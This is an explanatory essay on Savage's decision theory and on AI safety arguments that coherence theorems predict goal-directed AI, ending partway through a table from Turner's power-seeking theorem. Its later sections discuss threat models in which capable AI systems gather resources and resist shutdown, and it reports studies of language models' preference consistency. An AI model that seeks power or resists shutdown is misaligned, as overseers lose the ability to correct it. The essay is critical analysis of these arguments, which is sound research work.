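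Savage still thought the "look before you leap" principle worth studying. He writes that crossing a bridge when one comes to it means artificially limiting one's attention to a world small enough for the principle to apply. He could not give rules for choosing such a world, but thought it a matter of judgment and experience on which people mostly agree in practice. The critics are right that Savage restricted the theory, although their favorite phrase is about something more extreme.

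The chess example also suggests that a world can be too large in more than one way. Because the rules of chess are complete, a player could in principle list every possible game, but there are far too many to think through. An investor may instead have a short list of possibilities that leaves out the one that happens. Binmore counts games as small worlds almost by definition, which is right if "small" means completely specified, but not if it means that somebody can work out the whole plan.

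### How a coarse description goes wrong

Suppose some eggs smell fine but make people ill. The 90% chance that the sixth egg is "good" now splits into an 88% chance that it is safe and a 2% chance that it is contaminated, and eating a contaminated egg has a utility of −100. Breaking the egg into a saucer doesn't help, because the contamination is invisible.

| | Clean (88%) | Contaminated (2%) | Rotten (10%) | Expected utility |
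|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 10 | −100 | 0 | 6.80 |
| Saucer | 9 | −100 | 7 | 6.62 |
| Throw away | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7.12 |

The best act is to throw the egg away, which was the worst act in the smaller table. The arithmetic in that table was correct, but it listed "six-egg omelette" as a consequence with a utility of 10, when it was really a gamble between a good breakfast and food poisoning. The average utility of breaking a "good" egg into the bowl is (0.88 × 10 − 0.02 × 100)/0.90, or about 7.6. With averages like this in the "good" column, the two-state table gives the same three expected utilities as the larger one.

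Ignoring a distinction is therefore harmless if the coarse utilities are the right averages of the finer ones. This condition is a bridge premise, and the cook cannot check it without considering contamination, which the small table was meant to let him ignore.

Savage's subtler worry was that a person's preferences in a small world can obey all seven axioms and still yield the wrong probabilities. In his example, Jones is thinking of buying a convertible. Owning one looks like a definite consequence, but its value depends on whether Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm. Suppose the probability of the holiday is 50%, and the convertible is worth 30 more than nothing if he goes and 10 more if he doesn't, so 20 more on average.

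Now offer Jones a ticket that wins the convertible if he gets his holiday. It is worth 0.5 × 30, or 15. Another ticket wins the convertible if a number drawn from 1 to 100 is 75 or lower, and this is worth 0.75 × 20, which is also 15. Jones is indifferent between them. If we treat the convertible as a prize of fixed value, we have to conclude that he thinks the holiday 75% likely. In general,

small-world probability of an event = its real probability × (advantage of the prize if the event happens) ÷ (average advantage of the prize).

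Jones's choices between tickets for the convertible are all still correct, because the wrong probability makes up for the wrong value. But using the 75% for another purpose can lead to mistakes. For example, a $60 bet that pays $100 if he gets the holiday would seem to gain $15 on average, when it actually loses $10 on average.

The two sets of probabilities agree if the average advantage of one prize over another is the same whichever small-world event happens. Lottery numbers normally satisfy this condition, because they don't affect how useful a car is. But Savage found no way to check the condition in general without taking the complete description of the world, his "grand world", "much too seriously". He thought the chance of being misled was remote, but called the lack of a practical test a reason for caution.

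### Binmore on the lost restriction

According to Binmore, later Bayesians kept Savage's theorem but forgot the work a person has to do before it applies. As he reads Savage, a person he calls Alice starts with gut feelings. She imagines each possible course of events and asks what she would believe after seeing it. Her answers will probably be inconsistent, so she adjusts them until they are consistent. A single prior, or probability function, can summarise her beliefs only after she has done this. Bayes' rule then recovers from the prior the beliefs she has already worked out for each course of events, so applying it takes no further judgment.

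Many modern Bayesians start with a prior and treat updating it as the whole of rational learning, but they have trouble explaining where the prior comes from. One answer is to give events equal probabilities when there is no reason to think one more likely than another, but this requires already having a list of events. Theorems that guarantee convergence on the truth require a finite list of states and a prior that gives each of them some probability, so they don't help if the true state isn't on the list.

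Binmore's main example of such an omission is the credit crunch of 2007–2008. If Alice has been surprised by something she never thought of, it may be sensible for her to change her mind about the relative likelihood of two events just because her list of states has changed. Doing so would be irrational if she had considered every possibility in advance.

Some of Binmore's history is interpretation. The passage about the proverbs does not mention adjusting gut feelings, and he supports that part with Luce and Raiffa's summary of Savage's views. In an earlier paper, *Making decisions in large worlds*, he describes the second half of Savage's book as an attempt at a quite different theory for large worlds. Savage's own outline is more modest. He calls the theory of the early chapters too idealised for immediate application and looks for compromises in the methods statisticians already use.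 Binmore also does not survey how many economists believe that the theory applies everywhere.

Binmore's logical point doesn't depend on what Savage thought. If the true state is missing from the list, a premise of the argument fails. Despite his rhetoric, Binmore keeps the theory for games and as a modelling tool, and he accepts Bayesian statistics when similar priors have worked well before.

Brighton and Gigerenzer have a related complaint about the words "rational" and "optimal". To pack 12 ounces of soup in as little tin as possible, a manufacturer can use geometry and safely claim that no other design uses less. If the tin is uniformly thick, the best cylinder is as tall as it is wide. A manufacturer designing a flight control system can't safely make such a claim, because the conditions are too complex and uncertain. Brighton and Gigerenzer call the use of small-world methods on a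 large-world problem "Savage's problem". They are especially interested in inference from experience, as when an animal uses the food it has found to guess where more will be.

Even the can has some premises to check, such as whether the lid needs thicker metal than the sides, but the manufacturer can name and measure them. Brighton and Gigerenzer have good reason to object when somebody calls a flight control system optimal because it is optimal in a model. But their objection doesn't show that a simpler method would make a safer aircraft; that would require comparing the two.

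### Can we just add more states?

Savage himself replies that a missing state is not a defect in the theory, because we can always add it. If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil an omelette, he can use four states instead of two, one for each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette. If he wants to plan for a rotten egg, he can add acts such as "break it into the bowl and, if it is rotten, have toast". Savage thought it obvious that adding states works in every case.

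Splitting the states more finely works well when the cook in Savage's omelette example can put his ignorance into a question, but the number of cases grows very quickly. With the two states and six consequences in Savage's table, there are 6² = 36 possible acts, and his axioms require a ranking of all of them, including many that the cook could never perform. Ten more yes-or-no questions raise the number of states to 2,048 and the number of acts to 6^2048, which has 1,594 digits. Savage deliberately pretends that thinking takes no effort. He suspected that including this effort formally would lead to an endless regress, since deciding how much to think also takes thought.

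A possibility that nobody has thought of is harder to handle. The cook can add a state called "something else" and give it a probability, but he can't say what each act would lead to in that state, so he has no utilities to put in the table. A description of the whole history of the universe would leave nothing out, but Savage considered it too vague to use and doubted that anyone could make it precise without losing its universality. Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, quotes a letter in which Savage told the economist Robert Aumann that an "ultimate" analysis of consequences "probably" does not exist.

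Defenders of Savage's theory can fairly say that they don't need a complete description of the world. A cook only has to include the differences that would change his decision, and most of the history of the universe wouldn't. This is sensible, but the difficulty is then judging whether he has left out anything important. The axioms can't be used to check this, since they apply to whatever list of states he chooses.

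### Agents who discover new states

Some theorists have tried to account mathematically for decision makers whose lists of states are incomplete. In Savage's framework, having a six-egg omelette is no different from choosing an act that leads to a six-egg omelette in every state. Modica lets the two differ. A cook who suspects that his list of states is incomplete would rather have the omelette than the act, in case something he hasn't thought of goes wrong. If the consequence is bad, he would rather have the act, because something unforeseen might improve the outcome. The more the cook trusts his model, the smaller the difference.

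Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, considers what happens when the list of states changes. In his example, a planner who has to site a nuclear power plant on an island has not thought of tsunamis, so his list is not exhaustive. If he has thought of tsunamis but not of the direction they might come from, the list is exhaustive in that respect but too coarse. A list of outcomes can be incomplete in the same two ways.

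Dietrich gives the agent a separate set of states, outcomes and preferences for each level of awareness. He proves that an agent who satisfies six axioms maximises expected utility at every level, and that the axioms limit how the agent's utilities and probabilities may change between levels. The utilities of outcomes present at both levels may change only in their zero and unit. The probabilities of events present at both levels all change in the same proportion. A third rule requires that enough probabilities never change. If awareness is fixed, the axioms reduce to Savage's, so Savage's theorem is a special case.

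Suppose the planner gives a damaging storm a probability of 20%, a fire 10% and a normal year 70%. He then learns about tsunamis and gives them 10%. The other probabilities have to shrink to 18%, 9% and 63%, so a storm is still twice as likely as a fire.

This extends the theorem's scope, but the planner still has to think of tsunamis himself and then decide how likely they are. Binmore would also reject the rule of proportional change in some cases, because he thinks a big enough surprise can justify rethinking everything. A planner who realises that he overlooked the threat from the sea might well decide that he had underestimated storms too.

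The rule also doesn't prevent an event's description from affecting its probability. Dietrich imagines someone who thinks a war between two countries is likely. When this person divides the war into an attack by one country and an attack by the other, they find each unlikely, and so find the war unlikely as well. Dietrich needs a stronger rule to exclude this.

### The Allais gambles in the grand world

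Describing a decision problem in more detail doesn't change what an expected-utility maximiser chooses, provided the utility of each coarse outcome is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the finer outcomes it contains. More detail can change the choice in rival theories, including the one the philosopher Lara Buchak designed to accommodate the Allais paradox, a well-known problem for Savage's theory.

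The problem comes from the economist Maurice Allais. A lottery has 100 tickets, and people choose first between A and B, then between C and D:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |

Many people choose A, because they don't want to risk a certain million, and C, because the chances of winning are similar and the prize is much bigger. This combination violates the sure-thing principle. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so they should not affect either choice. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to D and B is identical to C. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer D to C.

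Savage's version had prizes half this size. He first made the popular choices. After laying out the tickets in a table like this one, he changed his mind about the second pair and concluded that he had corrected an error. Buchak thinks the popular choices can be rational. In her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, an agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. In her main example, the function squares the probability, so an agent gives little weight to unlikely gains.

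Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, object that the theory gives this result only in a small world. They take Buchak's utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for winning nothing, $1 million and $5 million. In the small world, A is certain to yield 1, but in real life someone who wins $1 million might still fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit. Thoma and Weisberg therefore replace each fixed utility with a bell curve centred on that value, with a standard deviation of 0.2, to represent everything else that might happen.

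| | Expected utility | Buchak's theory, small world | Buchak's theory, grand world |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.887 |
| B | 1.09 | 0.990 | 0.900 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.020 | −0.073 |
| D | 0.11 | 0.012 | −0.079 |

With the fixed prizes, Buchak's theory recommends the popular choices, A and C. With the bell curves, it recommends B and C, as expected utility does with these numbers. A loses its main attraction because its outcome is no longer certain.

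Buchak can't easily avoid this by staying in the small world, because the values her theory assigns depend on how we group outcomes. A gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 has a risk-weighted value of 5/9. If we first combine 0 and 1 into a single outcome, with a risk-weighted value of 1/4, the gamble's value falls to 4/9. Buchak therefore requires that outcomes include everything the agent cares about.

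The result depends on the bell curves as well as on the theory. When Thoma and Weisberg reduce the standard deviation to 0.1, the theory again allows the popular choices if the agent raises probabilities to a power between 2.05 and almost 2.9. At 0.19 the power has to lie between 2.5 and 2.6, and at 0.2 they find none that works. They consider a standard deviation as low as 0.1 absurd, since it makes the agent almost certain that bad luck will never cost her the equivalent of a million dollars. They also think squaring probabilities is already extreme, because an agent who does it would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299. Letting wealth reduce the later uncertainty helps only for a narrow range of values.

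Thoma and Weisberg concede that a different risk function, or a more realistic picture of the rest of life, might still give the popular choices, and they don't claim to have refuted Buchak. A defender could also let the agent decide how much detail matters to her, as the philosopher Edward McClennen suggested. But then her rational choice under the theory could switch from the certain million to the gamble once she starts thinking about what might happen to the money.

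## From consistency axioms to predictions about AI agents

Some AI safety researchers have used theorems about expected utility to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. They reason that a system with inconsistent preferences will lose things it values, and that a capable system will avoid this. They conclude that a capable system will maximise expected utility and pursue its goals in ways that endanger people. The theorem they cite most often, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s, is correct but covers only a small part of this reasoning.

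### The theorem and its four axioms

Unlike Savage, von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given. Their agent compares lotteries, each of which gives every possible outcome a known probability, and her preferences have to satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z.
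- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise to one that gives Y with probability p and Z otherwise.
- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. If the agent violates even one axiom, no such function exists.

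To see where the utilities come from, suppose Ann prefers a week at the beach to a week in the mountains, and a week in the mountains to a week at home. We can set the utility of the beach at 1 and of home at 0. The axioms imply that there is some chance of the beach, with home otherwise, that she finds exactly as good as the mountains for certain. If that chance is 70%, the mountains have a utility of 0.7. Independence implies that we can replace the mountains with this gamble inside any other gamble without changing how good it is to her. She is therefore indifferent between an 80% chance of the mountains and a 56% chance of the beach, with home otherwise in both cases, so she prefers that chance of the mountains to a 50% chance of the beach.

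The 0.7 is an as-if description of Ann's preferences, meaning that it fits her choices but need not reflect what produces them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who has criticised his field's use of the theorem, treats it as a way to shorten such descriptions. With 500 outcomes, there are 124,750 pairs to compare and infinitely many lotteries, but if the axioms hold, 500 numbers are enough to work out every choice.

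### The argument for dangerous agents

Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an online explainer, shows how inconsistent preferences can lose someone money, using an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. A woman prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. If she takes a $20 taxi whenever she can move to a city she prefers, after three rides she is back where she started and has spent $60. A series of trades like this is called a money pump. Going round the loop is a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy (here, staying where she is) is better in some respect she cares about and worse in none.

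The argument generalises from this example. Written out in full, it runs:

1. Unless some utility function fits an agent's preferences, the agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So some utility function will fit the preferences of such systems.
4. If a utility function fits a system's preferences, the system pursues goals, in the sense that it steers towards the same outcomes from many different starting points.
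5. A highly capable system whose goals differ from ours is dangerous, because it will gather resources and resist being switched off.

The last premise depends on separate arguments about power-seeking. The others depart from the theorem by introducing exploitation, which does not appear in any of the axioms, by treating an as-if description as a goal inside the system, and by turning a standard for rational choice into a prediction of behavior.

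### What the cited theorems prove

Thornley, the philosopher who proposed agents with incomplete preferences, checked the theorems people cite for premise 1 and found that none of them states it.

| Theorem | What it proves | Why it doesn't establish premise 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | A utility function fits preferences that satisfy certain axioms | Dominated strategies don't come into it |
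| Dutch book theorems | An agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability | It constrains beliefs and leaves preferences free |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms work like probabilities | It concerns neither preferences nor losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, all of them above zero | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

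The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes two of the four axioms that the argument needs to establish. Thornley thinks premise 1 may come from a derivation that Omohundro published in 2007. That derivation leaves out completeness, so it treats an agent without cycles in its preferences as one that can rank everything. But an agent whose only preference is for tea over coffee has no cycles and still can't rank tea against water.

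Some readers objected that Thornley defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. On a looser definition, a coherence theorem is any result of the form "if you avoid harming yourself in sense X, you have consistency property Y", and many such results exist. In Shah's example, an agent can say, for any two possible worlds, how much it would pay to move from the first to the second, with a negative number if it would have to be paid. Suppose no sequence of moves that returns to its starting world costs the agent money overall. Then if the agent would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and pay again to move to world 3, it must demand payment to return to world 1, because otherwise the round trip would be a money pump.

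Thornley agrees that this is a theorem, but points out that it shows only that the agent has no cycles. The theorem also assumes completeness without listing it as a premise, because an agent that can name a price for every move has already compared every pair of worlds. Shah mentions this himself. He thinks it unreasonable to expect an English summary of a theorem to include every premise, but accepts that it shouldn't leave out one that seriously limits the result.

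By the end of the exchange, the two men agreed on almost everything except whether people had been making a major error. Thornley defines "coherence theorem" narrowly, to match the claim that the argument for dangerous agents requires. Under a wider definition, some theorems would count as coherence theorems, but premise 1 would remain unproven because completeness would still need a justification.

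### A money pump against incomplete preferences

Completeness is a real constraint on preferences, even though an agent who has to choose between two things will end up with one of them. An agent can lack a preference in two ways. Someone choosing between two jars with $10 in each is indifferent, and would prefer either jar if it held an extra dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, even if the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap. Completeness forbids it, because it requires anyone who prefers neither option to be indifferent, and someone indifferent between the egg and the album would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album.

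The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents with such gaps in 1997. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, and has a gap between B and each of the others. She can take A now or pass it up. If she passes it up, she chooses between B and A−. Since she doesn't prefer A to B, she might pass up A. Since she doesn't prefer B to A−, she might then take A−. She would end up with only the egg when she could have had the dollar too, even though she knew all the offers from the start.

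The taxi passenger has to take every ride to act on her preferences, but Chang's agent could have taken A at the beginning, or B at the end, without acting against any preference. Thornley therefore proposes that she never choose an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Once she has turned down A, she can't take A−, so she takes B. This policy blocks every money pump of this kind.

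The policy also never requires her to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance which trades she will face, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she passes up A and then has to choose between B and C. The policy would make her act against a preference if it ruled out B, because she prefers A to B, and left her with C, which she likes less than B. But by transitivity she also prefers A to C, so if she had foreseen this choice, she would have taken A.

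Without that foresight, she might give up A expecting B, then find that only A− and something worse are left. Thornley answers that we can then blame her ignorance rather than her preferences. This is fair if the question is whether incomplete preferences are irrational. It's less reassuring for forecasting, because a deployed AI system seldom knows every offer it will get. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley discusses a policy of this type, the Caprice Rule, and grants that an agent using it has to look ahead far enough to see that one trade makes another possible. He also raises the objection that real agents will sometimes fail to do this.

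The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives money-pump arguments for all four axioms, including Chang's for completeness. He notes that his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so the case for all four depends on Chang's pump or something like it. A defender of completeness can object to Thornley's policy because options that are no longer available shouldn't affect what one chooses now. She can also argue that preferences are defective if they even permit a sure loss. Both points have some weight as claims about rationality, but neither gives us a reason to expect an AI system to have complete preferences, since a system that follows Thornley's policy doesn't suffer the loss.

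### Any behaviour maximises something

Suppose a utility function does fit an AI system's choices. Shah argues that this alone would tell us nothing about whether the system has a goal, because we can find such a function for any policy at all. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and a the next action. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy scores 1 at every step, and any policy that departs from it scores less. If a wrong action could give the system extra steps, we can set U to 0 from the first departure onward. A robot that lies on the floor and twitches maximises a function of this kind. So does the taxi passenger, who on this reading wanted a tour of the Bay Area.

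These functions are useless for prediction because nobody can write one down without already knowing what the system will do. But Shah points out that the theorem doesn't exclude them, since it allows any outcomes, including whole histories of the world, and lets any numbers be assigned to them. He adds that if a system could perfectly predict a deterministic world, it would have no lotteries to compare. The axioms would then require little more than a transitive ranking of outcomes, and few people would expect to derive a danger to humanity from that.

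Shah does think people are likely to build AI systems with goals, because of what people want from such systems and how they train them. He objects only to presenting this conclusion as a consequence of mathematics.

John Wentworth and David Lorell reply in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). They say that the question was never whether a system maximises some utility function over anything whatever. It was whether the system maximises utility over something in particular, such as the state of the world at a later time. Their theorem has three main assumptions:

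- Time runs in steps up to a final time T. At each step the agent's action may depend on the time and on the current state, which the agent knows.
- The current state and the action together determine the next state, so chance plays no part.
- Only the state at time T has any value. Nothing that happens on the way counts.

Suppose an agent can travel for free between San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose at every step, but always stays where it is. When it starts in San Francisco, it could go to Oakland, so staying is optimal only if San Francisco is worth at least as much as Oakland. When it starts in Oakland, the same reasoning requires Oakland to be worth at least as much as San Francisco. This also applies to San Jose, so the policy is optimal only if all three cities have the same value. By contrast, a policy of always going to Oakland is optimal for any values that rank Oakland highest.

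The proof extends this to any number of states. The value of a state before time T is the value of the best final state reachable from it. If the agent sometimes moves to state X when Y was available, and at the same time step sometimes does the reverse, its policy is optimal only if X and Y have equal value. The final states that the agent reaches from X and from Y must then be equally valuable too. If a chain of such equalities links every final state, the policy is optimal only if all final states have equal value. Otherwise, the policy is optimal for some assignment of unequal values.

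This is a real constraint on behaviour, and it doesn't depend on trades or on anyone trying to exploit the agent. Wentworth and Lorell expect it to carry over to agents that are only nearly optimal, with approximate equalities in place of exact ones. They also describe its limits. If earlier steps can have value too, any policy is optimal for some set of rewards, and Shah's construction works again. If the agent is unsure which state it is in, the proof breaks down completely. And because the theorem involves no uncertainty, it can't show that an agent must have probabilities.

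The theorem also assumes completeness, because it gives each final state a number. An agent with a preferential gap between each pair of cities might well stay put in all three, and it would never end up in a city it liked less than one it could have been in. The theorem correctly implies that no assignment of unequal values makes this policy optimal, but it doesn't follow that the agent has made a mistake.

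A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* complains that people conflate two claims. The first, which hardly anybody disputes, is that a utility function fits a system's behaviour. The second is that the system works like a utility maximiser inside, or maximises utility over some limited set of resources that makes it frightening. The commenter asks why we should expect a superintelligent system to be among the smaller group that fits the second claim. Shah accepts that these theorems constrain an agent once we specify which resources it needs and which outcomes it cares about. A forecaster still has to give a reason to think an AI system will care about such outcomes.

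### A pressure towards consistency

Gustafsson's arguments are about what rationality requires, so they don't by themselves support premise 2, which predicts what AI systems will do. People often break the axioms, as the Allais gambles showed, so the prediction also needs a reason to expect that some process will make AI systems obey them. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes three such processes. An agent may notice that its preferences conflict and revise them. Its makers, or a selection process that rewards success, may make it more consistent. Consistent agents may also outcompete inconsistent ones.

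Grace thinks Shah's argument misses these pressures because it treats the question as one of logic. In her view, consistency matters if it makes some behaviours more likely than others, even if it makes none impossible. She also denies that a system is consistent just because an observer can find a utility function that fits what it does. In her example, a software assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays an extra dollar for morning classes he can't attend. If the assistant wants the user to have a good membership and to keep his money, but weighs these aims differently in each deal, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could say it wanted exactly this series of purchases.

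Grace expects such changes to be small. A creature that will trade anything from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about 12, and is unlikely to start wanting an elaborate sequence of purchases. She therefore guesses that a system under this pressure will keep roughly the same aims and pursue them with less waste, which makes it more goal-directed. This argument is better than the theorem alone because it explains why AI systems might move towards the dangerous kind of utility function and away from the twitching kind.

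She acknowledges that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and that hundreds of thousands of years of it have not made humans consistent. She also says the argument may not apply at all to a system that has nothing like preferences. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* takes a similar middle position, calling Shah's argument technically sound but saying that it misses an important connection between the axioms and goals.

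For AI systems, the most obvious source of pressure is training, which changes a system in whatever way improves its score. Premise 2 and the conclusions drawn from it follow only if several things are true of training.

The score would have to depend on what the system brings about. Defenders of the argument can point out that almost any training environment that grades later outcomes will penalize a system for repeatedly returning to where it started, and that natural selection does the same to animals. This supports the forecast for systems trained on long tasks with measurable results, but gives less support for systems rewarded for predicting text or for single replies that people like.

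Inconsistency would also have to cost the system money often enough to lower its average score noticeably. If a system loses $60 to a money pump in one training run out of 10,000, its average score falls by 0.6 cents. Training may never remove a flaw with such a small effect, especially if scores vary by several dollars for other reasons.

Then training would have to fix the flaw by completing the system's preferences. Thornley's policy avoids the same losses, so a system that follows it gets the same score as one with complete preferences. Finally, the consistency would have to carry over to choices unlike those in training. A system could learn to be perfectly consistent about money and still have no settled preferences about its own shutdown, which is the case that worries people. These conditions are all empirical, and some may well hold for some systems.

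### Are language models' choices consistent?

Researchers have begun to test the axioms on language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes by answering "A" or "B". The pairs came from a set of 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and averaged the answers.

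They then fitted a Thurstone model, a statistical model in which the utility of each outcome varies at random around a mean μ with variance σ². If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)).

The fit improved as language models grew larger. Among the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% for coin flips. The utility of a lottery also came closer to the average utility of its outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the fitted values were disturbing, such as those for OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about 10 American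 lives. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models.

The evidence on transitivity is fairly strong, but the evidence on completeness is much weaker. Mazeika and colleagues measure completeness by how decisive the answers are, and their format doesn't let a language model decline to choose. A model that always picks the first option will score 50% after averaging, exactly as if it were indifferent. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) instead counts an answer that changes with the order of the options as a violation of completeness, along with answers such as "undecidable", so the same model could pass one test and fail the other.

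*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested choices between investment portfolios. Most language models scored almost perfectly on completeness. On transitivity, Qwen 3 (8B) had the lowest score, 0.957, while OpenAI's frontier systems and Llama 3.1 (70B) scored 1.000. But the models failed the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option not change the relative odds of choosing the first two. This condition is different from the independence axiom in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, so failing it doesn't show that the models violate that axiom. Some models also treated two identical portfolios differently.

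Results for moral choices are more mixed. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave each language model 12 sets of short scenarios, which varied in severity and presentation order. The models' choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles in most sets, but no model's choices were transitive in all 12.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) make the most direct challenge to the idea that each language model has a single ranking. They gave seven open-weight language models every pair from lists of 50 jokes, 50 people to sacrifice in a car accident, 50 cities to compare by population and 50 isotopes to compare by half-life, using four wordings and presenting each pair in both orders. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than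 an old woman, but strongly chose to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

The test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If an agent chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, it must choose x over z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In nearly every case, the language models violated this condition more than sampling error could explain. Keeping the wording and the order of the options fixed did not remove the violations.

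Chawla and colleagues suggest that each language model behaves as if it drew from several consistent rankings. Such a mixture can produce cycles. A model that uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB a third of the time each will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability two thirds. On the car-accident task, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.57 for human answers. The largest figures are less certain, because in simulations the method became less accurate with five rankings.

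These rankings probably don't all represent values. Fitting OLMo 3 7B's comparisons of city populations took an effective 4.86 rankings. Those comparisons have right answers, so the different rankings can only be different patterns of error. *Do large language models rank moral values?* also found little sign of mixtures. No language model's choices fitted a mixture of rankings in most of its scenario sets.

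Chawla and colleagues present their results as evidence against the Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues used, but this goes beyond the scope of their test. Strong stochastic transitivity follows if the random variation is the same for every item, whereas Mazeika and colleagues let each outcome have its own variance. Suppose A+ has a mean of 1, A a mean of 0 and B a mean of −0.1, with variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 25. The formula gives a 99% chance of choosing A+ over A, 51% for A over B and 59% for A+ over B. Strong stochastic transitivity would require the last figure to be at least 99%, so these choices violate it even though they come from a single ranking. Cycles like the one with the athlete are harder to reconcile with the Thurstone model, because in any pair the outcome with the higher mean is always more likely to be chosen.

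The same example shows how hard it is to detect incomplete preferences. An agent with a preferential gap between B and each of the others would always choose A+ over A, and might choose at random whenever B was on offer. The Thurstone model can approximate this pattern with a large variance for B, so a good fit doesn't prove that preferences are complete. A better test would be to improve one option slightly and check whether the choice changes, as with the dollar added to the Fabergé egg.

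A language model could also make perfectly consistent choices without wanting any of the outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested seven language models for this. They fitted utilities by the same method, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. They then told each model that it was competing to write the best essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. For each task, they compared an entry written for an outcome high in the model's ranking with one written for an outcome near the bottom. The judges, which were also language models, didn't know which was which.

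The entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of language model and task showed a reliable effect. The models could do better work, since urging them to try hard produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, with a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. Harmful consequences also affected their work, and when winning would have funded something harmful, their entries beat those with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time.

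This may be because the language models didn't believe the sponsor would pay, or had learned to put the same effort into any acceptable task. Their preferences might also show up in other behavior. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, who found that measured preferences predicted which donations language models recommended and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. For premise 4 to hold, the preferences would have to guide what a system does when nobody is asking it to choose between A and B.

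## From "most reward functions" to "likely behaviour"

The argument for dangerous agents ends with the premise that a capable AI system whose goals differ from ours will gather resources and resist being switched off. People usually support this premise with the instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in 2012. Bostrom expected many intelligent agents to pursue things like money and continued operation, because these help with almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalises part of this thesis and proves that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. The theorem does not justify concluding that AI systems will probably seek power, because that conclusion treats a share of reward functions as a probability of behaviour.

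### The waiting game

The theorem is about Markov decision processes. Each has a set of states and a set of actions, and the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state has a reward, and a reward n steps away is worth γⁿ times as much as the same reward now, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. An optimal policy earns the highest possible discounted total.

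Turner explains the idea with a small game in the blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. An agent can take some candy or wait. If it waits, it can then choose between chocolate and a hug. All three are end states, where the agent stays for good. If γ is close to 1, almost all the agent's reward comes from the end state, so it should go wherever the reward is highest. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3:

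| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Take the candy |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Take the candy |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Wait |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Wait |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Wait |
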